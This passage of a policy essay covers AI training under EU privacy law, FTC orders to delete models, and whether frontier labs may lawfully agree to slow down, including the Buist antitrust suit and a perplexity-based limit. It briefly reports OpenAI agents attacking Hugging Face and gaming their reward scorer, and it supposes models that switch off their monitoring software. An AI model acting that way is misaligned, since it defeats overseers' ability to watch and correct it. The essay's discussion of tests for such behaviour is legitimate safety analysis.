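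The EU may soon settle the question in the companies' favor. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their version on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article of the GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, under conditions described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). People could object to the use of their data whatever legal basis the company relied on. Sensitive data, such as health records, could appear in training sets only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

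The privacy group noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"*, argues that these safeguards add almost nothing because the rights they mention already exist. It fears that companies could use decades of old chats and posts for anything they describe as AI. Cornelißen notes that a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. Both points have some merit. For public posts, the change would mostly confirm what the Cologne court has already allowed. The risk is greater for old private data, because a company could now begin that weighing with a statute in its favor.

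None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states. Its political groups still disagreed widely in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### Orders to delete models

Since 2019 the FTC has ordered several companies that collected data unlawfully to delete both the data and the models trained on it. Deleting the data alone does little good if the company keeps the model. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained from breaking the law.

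| Company | Year | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Algorithms derived from Facebook users' data |
| Everalbum | 2021 | Face recognition models trained on customers' photos |
| WW (Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Models built with children's data collected without parents' consent |
| Ring | 2023 | Models derived from home videos that staff had no right to view |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Face recognition models built with shoppers' photos |

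Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, led customers to believe that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but for most of them it was already on and they could not turn it off. The company also used their photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The settlement covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the photos, so Everalbum could not keep a model on the grounds that some of the data used to develop it was lawful.

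That wording would also cover a frontier model, but nobody has tested it on one. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not defend itself, and the other companies settled. A lab with billions of dollars at stake would fight, and would argue in court that a small amount of unlawful data does not justify deleting a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

European regulators have a similar power. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a data protection authority could order a company to erase a model trained unlawfully. The member states' version of the Omnibus, however, would sometimes let the company filter the model's answers instead of erasing the model.

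### Sharing data with rivals

Competition authorities often want a dominant company to share data that privacy regulators want it to keep to itself. The Digital Markets Act tries to serve both aims. It restricts how Google combines people's data, but it also requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for and click, with personal data anonymized.

Search records are hard to make anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 customers, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one customer, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches for local businesses and for people who shared her surname.

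In the American search case, Google objected that the data sharing Judge Mehta ordered could expose its users. A common safeguard is to share a search only if enough different people have made it, and how well this works depends on how many people are required. Suppose 30 people each type the same 20 popular phrases, making 600 searches, and another 400 people each type something unique. If Google shares only phrases that at least 30 people have typed, its rivals receive 60% of the searches but fewer than 5% of the different phrases.

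The rare searches left out of the shared data are the ones rivals need most. Any search engine gets plenty of common searches, such as those for the weather, but only Google gets enough rare ones to learn what people want from them. Rare searches are also the most likely to identify someone. In Europe, Google set its threshold for sharing a search at 30 signed-in users over 13 months, and its rival DuckDuckGo complained that this left out about 99% of searches.

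Google has a commercial reason to prefer a high threshold, so it should not set it alone. Mehta set up a committee of technical experts to help decide the safeguards, and companies that receive the data must meet security standards and accept audits. This is a sensible compromise, but every additional recipient could leak or misuse the data. The data would also help OpenAI and others catch up with Google, which is a drawback for anyone worried about a race.

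Keeping data closed can also harm competition. In 2021 Apple began requiring other companies' iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people, while it applied looser rules to its own advertising. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it did this. The GDPR seems to have helped Google at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors shortly after the law took effect in 2018, and that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Google lost less than its smaller competitors. Much of the effect faded within the year, so the finding is not strong evidence of lasting harm.

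### Privacy law and catastrophic risk

Privacy law can reduce some dangers directly by limiting an assistant's access to people's messages and contacts, which makes it less useful for fraud, blackmail or surveillance if someone hijacks it. But the law regulates whose data a company uses, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A lab could comply fully with the GDPR while training a model on licensed books, scientific papers, computer code and problems written by other models, and that model might still be able to help someone start an epidemic.

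Less advertising money probably wouldn't slow frontier AI development much either. Meta estimated that Apple's tracking rule would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022, but its capital spending rose that year anyway, from about $19 billion to $32 billion. OpenAI is more exposed because it already loses money, but ads are a new and optional part of its income.

Strict privacy rules could interfere with safety work. A company has to look at what people ask its models to catch someone who is planning an attack. Google keeps Gemini chats for 72 hours even when the Keep Activity setting is off, and uses them, sometimes with human reviewers, to protect the public. A law that banned this would give ordinary users more privacy, but it would also make dangerous users harder to find. An exception for serious threats would avoid most of this conflict, provided the company could not use the same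 chats for training or ads.

The strongest action a privacy regulator can take quickly is to stop a service, as Italy's Garante did with ChatGPT. Few other regulators can act against an AI product within days. But the order applied only in Italy, and OpenAI could keep training models in the US.

A deletion order would require a lab to delete the model itself, but it would usually come too late. Suppose 1% of a model's training data was unlawful, and the lab needs four months and $1 billion to train a replacement on the other 99%. The replacement would be nearly as capable, so the order would cost the lab $1 billion, like a heavy fine, and delay only that lab by four months. The lab would probably have replaced the model by the time an investigation ended. If it had published the model for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models, an order against the lab could not recover the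 copies.

The order would set a lab back much further if it also covered later models. Labs often train a new model partly on text produced by an older one, so a regulator could argue that the whole family derives "in part" from the unlawful data. A lab that lost every model since 2023 might need a year or more to recover. But a court would have to accept that argument for the first time, and do so against a company whose products millions of businesses rely on. The lab's rivals could also keep working throughout.

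## Whether rivals may agree to slow down together

An order against one lab leaves its rivals free to keep working, so many people in the industry want the leading labs to slow down together. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

### From an open letter to a lawsuit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that no lab could be confident the others would pause too.

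Three years later, people inside the companies were asking for something similar. By late June 2026, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. On July 28, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that more than 1,200 of them signed.

Amodei took up the phrase on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but he now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

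His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access, as Anthropic has promised to do.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

The second step creates the antitrust problem, because a lab can take the first alone and governments would take the third. Amodei anticipated this and wanted the US government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his proposals the same day.

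On September 14 Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan. On September 18 the four subscribers sued.

### What the subscribers allege

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the subscribers claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and are asking for a jury trial, three times their losses, and an injunction ordering the companies to stop. As Stan points out, they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Under their theory, competitors have no right to agree on a pace even if their concerns are sincere.

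The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the proposal, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane's statement was the confirmation. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs think the coordination began months before September.

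An agreement can be unlawful even if the companies never sign anything or meet in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and demanded that they set minimum ticket prices for other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors joined a conspiracy by going along with a plan they knew the others had also received. Amodei's essay was a similar open invitation, but the AI executives mostly praised the idea and, unlike the distributors, did not change their contracts in response.

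That difference is the main weakness in the case. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. Lehane's confirmation of talks helps them, but the labs may have discussed safety tests or incident reports rather than a slowdown. None of the companies publicly named a date, a speed or a level of capability at which all four would slow down. Altman offered to "begin the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, but that is not a promise to delay anything. The evidence against SpaceXAI looks weakest, since Lehane did not mention it. Each company also had its own reasons for caution after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had paused some training in August without waiting for anyone.

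Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer in an antitrust case. Labs find a shared delay attractive because none of them loses sales to the others, and members of a cartel get the same benefit.

The plaintiffs will also have trouble proving harm. They sued six days after the essay, and to win damages they would have to show that, without the agreement, they would have had a better model by some date. An injunction is easier to get because it requires only a threat of injury.

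If the plaintiffs did prove harm, the damages could be large. Suppose 50 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year. Their loss would be $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that federal antitrust law gives that defendant no right to make the others contribute. A company that played a minor part in the talks could therefore owe as much as the one that started them.

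As of early December 2026, no ruling in the case had been reported. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss it, and the judge would decide only whether the plaintiffs' account is plausible. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand emails, meeting notes and release schedules, which would be much better evidence than essays and social media posts.

### Why limiting output is the classic offense

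Suppose the companies in an industry sell 100 million units at $10 each. They agree to make only 80 million, and the shortage pushes the price up to $13. Their revenue rises from $1 billion to $1.04 billion, while some customers pay more and others go without. The companies never discussed a price, but the result is the same as if they had fixed one. For this reason, as the Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output, like agreements to fix prices, under the per se rule.

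If AI companies agreed to slow down, a subscription might still cost $20 a month, but customers would get a less capable model than they would have had otherwise, and the companies would save money on chips and researchers.

Competition authorities have treated slower innovation as a harm before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled by promising not to make such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Both agreements held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would be delaying technology that might endanger it. A judge may find it hard to tell the difference, especially if the delay also postpones safety improvements.

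Courts make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA*, a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court weighed the harms and benefits of the limits because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. It still struck the limits down. An AI company could argue that its industry needs shared rules to survive a catastrophe. But each lab can build and sell a model without its rivals' agreement, so the comparison with football is weak.

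### The engineers' safety argument

Even if a court weighs harms and benefits, it may refuse to count safety as a benefit. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. The ban kept the society's roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer.

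The Supreme Court held that Congress chose competition when it passed the Sherman Act, assuming that competition would improve quality and safety as well as lower prices. A defendant can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition is harmful. The Court called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An exception for a dangerous industry would have to come from Congress.

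The case for pacing AI closely resembles the engineers' argument, since both start from the claim that competition makes companies cut corners. Companies could defend a shared test as a way to help customers choose a reliable model, but they could not use that defense for a delay meant mainly to protect outsiders.

The precedent leaves some room for argument. In 1993 a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement between MIT and the Ivy League universities to limit financial aid for students admitted to more than one of them. It told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement opened the universities to more poor students. But the universities were charities, and in 2021 the Supreme Court again said that exceptions to competition policy are a matter for Congress. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by dangerous test results, because the possible harm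 is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. A lab that joined such a pause would still risk years of litigation with an uncertain outcome.

European law is slightly more open to public-interest arguments than American law. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar association to ban partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The ban restricted competition, but it helped to ensure that lawyers practiced properly. In 2023, however, the court ruled that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition, and a cap on AI progress might be such an agreement. An American exemption would not protect the labs in Europe.

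### What companies may still do

Labs have several lawful ways to cooperate, and some give more protection than others.

| Route | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | A lab slows down and explains why | Rivals promise nothing |
| Petitioning government | Rivals jointly ask for a law, even one that reduces competition | Does not protect a private pact in the meantime |
| Standards body | Rivals write common technical tests | They are liable if they rig the standard |
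| Research venture | Rivals do joint research, which courts judge under the rule of reason | Excludes most limits on selling products |
| Review letter | The Justice Department says whether it intends to sue | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Defense Production Act | The president approves a voluntary agreement for national defense | Needs an administration that wants it |
| Legal requirement | Every lab obeys the same law | A legislature or regulator has to act |

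The right to petition comes from a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court protected a campaign by railroads for laws that would hurt trucking companies, even though the railroads wanted to weaken a competitor. The *Buist* plaintiffs accept this and, Fortune reports, do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

Standards bodies are useful but open to abuse. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipe. They won by 394 votes to 390. The makers argued that they were only petitioning government, which antitrust law allows, because many governments copied the association's standards into law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. A lab that packed a meeting to write a test only its own model could pass would face the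 same legal problem.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose an antitrust case over it. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on adversarial tests or on measuring a model's reliability. It probably wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, with narrow exceptions.

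A lab could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department can say that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. Felstead suspects that labs have not asked because they fear the last answer, since they would have drawn attention to their plan without learning whether the department would sue.

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these existing routes leave labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That seems right for research and testing, but only the options in the last two rows of the table offer much protection for a binding slowdown.

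### One problem and four responses

Suppose three leading labs find that their models sometimes switch off the software that monitors them.

The labs could start by sharing incident reports. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have an arrangement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The legal risk is low because each lab still decides for itself how to act on what it learns. But the reports should leave out prices and launch dates. If Google learned from a report that OpenAI's next model would be three months late, it could slow its own work, and competition would suffer even without an agreement. A neutral body could remove such details before passing the reports on.

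The labs could also write a common test that gives each model 1,000 chances to switch off the system that monitors it and counts how often it does. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They tested only models already released to the public, which Felstead sees as a possible shortcoming, and Felstead thinks clearer antitrust rules could lead to deeper cooperation. A common test carries fairly little legal risk if the labs publish the results and customers draw their own conclusions. The risk rises if the labs agree that nobody may sell a model that fails. If the test cost $20 million to run, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to leave the market.

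If the problem turned out to be serious, the labs might agree to delay their next models until all of them passed. This looks like an output restriction, and a court might condemn it under the per se rule. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a version with a mutual auditor. Each lab would sign a separate contract with the auditor, who would tell all of them to pause certain work if any lab's model failed, so a failure at OpenAI would still stop some work at Google. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct contract between the labs, because an independent auditor would apply an objective test.

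Labs will trust each other to keep to a joint delay only if they make firm promises, check compliance and punish cheating. Each of these steps makes the delay riskier in court, because a plaintiff could use it to prove an agreement. The labs could instead publish the same test and each decide alone to wait until its own model passed. That would be lawful if the decisions really were independent, but no lab would have any assurance that the others would wait.

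Finally, the labs could agree that nobody's models may improve by more than a certain amount every six months. This agreement would be the hardest to defend, because it would apply whether or not a particular model had a known fault and would have no natural end. It would also be the closest to what pacing means. If Congress imposed the same cap by law, labs would not be conspiring by obeying it.

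### Exemption, guidance or a legal mandate

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations, but some companies seem to want more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration means that it suspects them of trying to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. The two requests are consistent, though, since regulation could take years and the labs might want to cooperate in the meantime.

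In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills 2026) describes as a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats. Congress created a similar exemption in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. The bill would give lawyers more confidence about incident reports, which are already fairly safe legally, but it would not make a joint slowdown lawful.

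Felstead favors an exemption for sharing safety information and suggests other changes that could go further. Congress could amend the research venture law to allow pauses in response to a specific danger, as long as the process was transparent, time-limited and open to review. The Justice Department and the FTC could also replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines included safe harbors for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and for joint research with at least three independent competitors. The leading labs would probably not meet either test, so new guidelines would need to be based on the labs' conduct rather than their size. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines.

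For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked antitrust specialists about safety cooperation between rivals. Most wanted guidance but no antitrust exemption. Several thought the rule of reason could already handle genuine safety cooperation, and some suggested prompt review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the *Professional Engineers* ruling may prevent agencies from trading competition for safety, and that agencies lack the expertise to do so. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber did not name the respondents or say how many there were, so their answers are useful as arguments but don't show how common each view is among antitrust specialists.

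Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose instead a structure for safety talks that would serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". This could keep the talks from drifting into prices and launch dates. It could not by itself make an agreement to delay models lawful, so it would have to exclude the limits on progress in Amodei's second step.

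The preference for guidance makes sense for incident reports and tests, where the law is already favorable and lawyers' caution is the main obstacle. Guidance is poorly suited to a slowdown, because the *Buist* plaintiffs did not need an agency's permission to sue and judges do not have to follow agency guidelines. A review letter would not have stopped the plaintiffs either.

A legal mandate to slow down has two advantages over an exemption: it would bind every lab, and a public authority would set the pace. Under an exemption, the labs would choose the pace and decide who takes part, and a lab that stayed out could take customers from those that joined. But Congress might act too late or set the wrong limit. Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

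The Defense Production Act lets companies make a voluntary agreement under government supervision, after the attorney general has found that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An administration that took the AI danger seriously could try the same approach without a new law. President Trump's officials would first have to change their view that safety measures protect the leading AI companies from competition, and they would have to show that slowing AI helps national defense.

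### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman went beyond shared tests and proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

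Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Testers record the probability p that it gave to the word that actually came next. For a passage of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the four words of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

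The measure is attractive because it takes little effort to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a model with a perplexity of 7.4 would reach about 5.9 with ten times the computing power. A lab could therefore use small training runs to estimate when a large one would cross a limit.

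However, comparing models with people at predicting text is awkward. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted text better than people did. Models passed human level on this measure long before they could do most human jobs, so someone would have to work out which perplexity corresponds to which dangerous ability.

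Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Under a limit, a lab would want its model to score worse on a benchmark, whereas labs usually game benchmarks to score better, for example by training on the test questions. The lab could do this by lowering the probabilities its model reports for the correct words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 80% has a perplexity of 1.25. If the lab spread the probabilities out so that the correct word got 50%, the perplexity would rise to 2, which is a worse score. The correct word would still be the most probable one, so the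 model could still write the same text. Inspectors could detect this only if they had access to the model.

A lab could also change how its model divides text. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the model treats the word as one unit, its perplexity is 16. If it treats the word as two units and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word equally well. Testers can prevent this by measuring perplexity per letter. It is harder to stop a lab from training its model without the kinds of text that testers use. The model would predict the test passages poorly but might still be excellent at writing code or finding security flaws.

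Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem because a lab could use it to keep improving a model after reaching its perplexity limit, without cheating. A model that practices tasks for rewards can get much better at them without getting better at predicting ordinary text, so the lab could put all its spare computing power into such practice. This might be worse for safety than having no limit, since rewards can teach a model to trick the system that scores it. OpenAI had paused this kind of training in August after its agents did something similar.

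A limit would therefore need several measures, including tests of what a model can do with tools, and an independent party to keep the test questions secret. Labs can publish perplexity figures without agreeing to anything, but if they adopted a shared limit before the government required one, the *Buist* plaintiffs would no longer have to piece together an agreement from essays and social media posts. Legal limits and self-imposed limits don't depend on a promise from a rival. Amodei now wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement written into law, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to Parekh.

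## How AI companies influence the rules that govern them

Amodei wants Congress to limit the pace of his own industry, and companies like his spend heavily to influence Congress. Critics of the industry suspect AI companies of weakening regulation to protect their profits, while critics of regulation suspect the leading companies of asking for rules to keep out smaller rivals. The latter would be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it governs.

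The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that a rule can have both sincere and selfish supporters. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained from the bans because they could sell alcohol illegally while shops were closed. Amodei could therefore be sincere about the danger of AI and still propose rules that help Anthropic.

### Lobbying in Washington

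Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The older companies still spend the most. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

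Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that in the second quarter Meta spent nearly $6 million on lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The six companies paid 324 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. Those three companies' combined spending rose another 23% in the third quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

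These sums are tiny for the companies. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $1.97 million in about 16 minutes. The totals also leave out personal access to officials. For example, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI.

Lobbying disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but rarely what it asked for. Anthropic's listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, accuses Meta of trying to add legal immunity from child safety claims to a bill on children's online safety. If the accusation is true, Meta clearly tried to weaken a law for profit, but the case has little to do with frontier AI.

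### The 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors spent far more on the November 2026 elections than on lobbying. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

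| Network | Main backers | Aim | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light federal rules that override state laws | Helped defeat Alex Bores; lost the South Carolina Senate race |
| Public First | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit, and Amodei | Stronger safeguards | Lost with Bores; helped unseat a Colorado congressman |
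| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians who favor the industry | Mostly state races, so not in the $79 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $25 million together. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent in 50 races. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million. Part of the difference may be money for an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

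Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow its gifts to be used for election work. But when a company pays for a group's other work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that supported Bores.

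Meta concentrated on the states, where most AI laws have passed. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million through four committees to help friendly candidates from both parties.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that Leading the Future disliked. In the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

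It also failed in the competitive November race where it spent the most, about $5 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a candidate who later lost in November, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

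A committee can still claim a high success rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as the crypto industry's "back the winners" strategy, which Leading the Future copied. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won their primaries, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Such spending might still buy goodwill, or discourage other legislators from sponsoring a bill like Bores's, though nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. But Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the election results mostly support him.

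### Where the companies stood on particular laws

A company's position on a specific bill is better evidence of what it wants than its general calls for regulation. Two California bills were good tests of what companies wanted.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and pay for outside audits, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

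In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their own AI laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for the ban. The Senate then removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal override of state laws | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported | Opposed the ten-year ban | Releases none; wants tests for those near the frontier |
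| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against | Wanted it for companies that cooperate with the federal government | Released some; wanted limits on Chinese models |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse | Supported | Releases smaller models |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against, then called it a positive step | Supported | Released its Llama models, then became more selective |

Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have covered his own company.

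Business interests explain many of these positions. In 2024 Meta was the leading American company giving away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and it objected that SB 1047 could make it responsible for what strangers did with them. Google and OpenAI had less to fear from that liability, but they also opposed the bill and said Congress should make the rules. Congress had made hardly any, so blocking state laws would have left very little regulation.

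OpenAI has sometimes favored rules that would hurt its rivals, but it has usually resisted rules that would bind OpenAI itself. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models, which could have kept out newcomers. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The same year, OpenAI urged the government to consider banning some Chinese models, which compete with its own.

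Anthropic's support for SB 53 goes against the first suspicion, because the law applies to Anthropic. But the law required little new from the company, which had already published its own safety policy in 2023.

### The capture argument

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of using fear to get rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks predicts that a regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and put the US at a disadvantage to China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

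In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that compulsory testing and complicated paperwork cost too much for small companies, and that limits on open-weight models would push their users towards paid services like Anthropic's. He also objects to the controls on chip exports to China that Amodei supports, because he thinks they have mainly encouraged China to build its own chips. Anthropic gains when Chinese labs have fewer chips, though the controls also reduce sales for Nvidia, one of Anthropic's investors.

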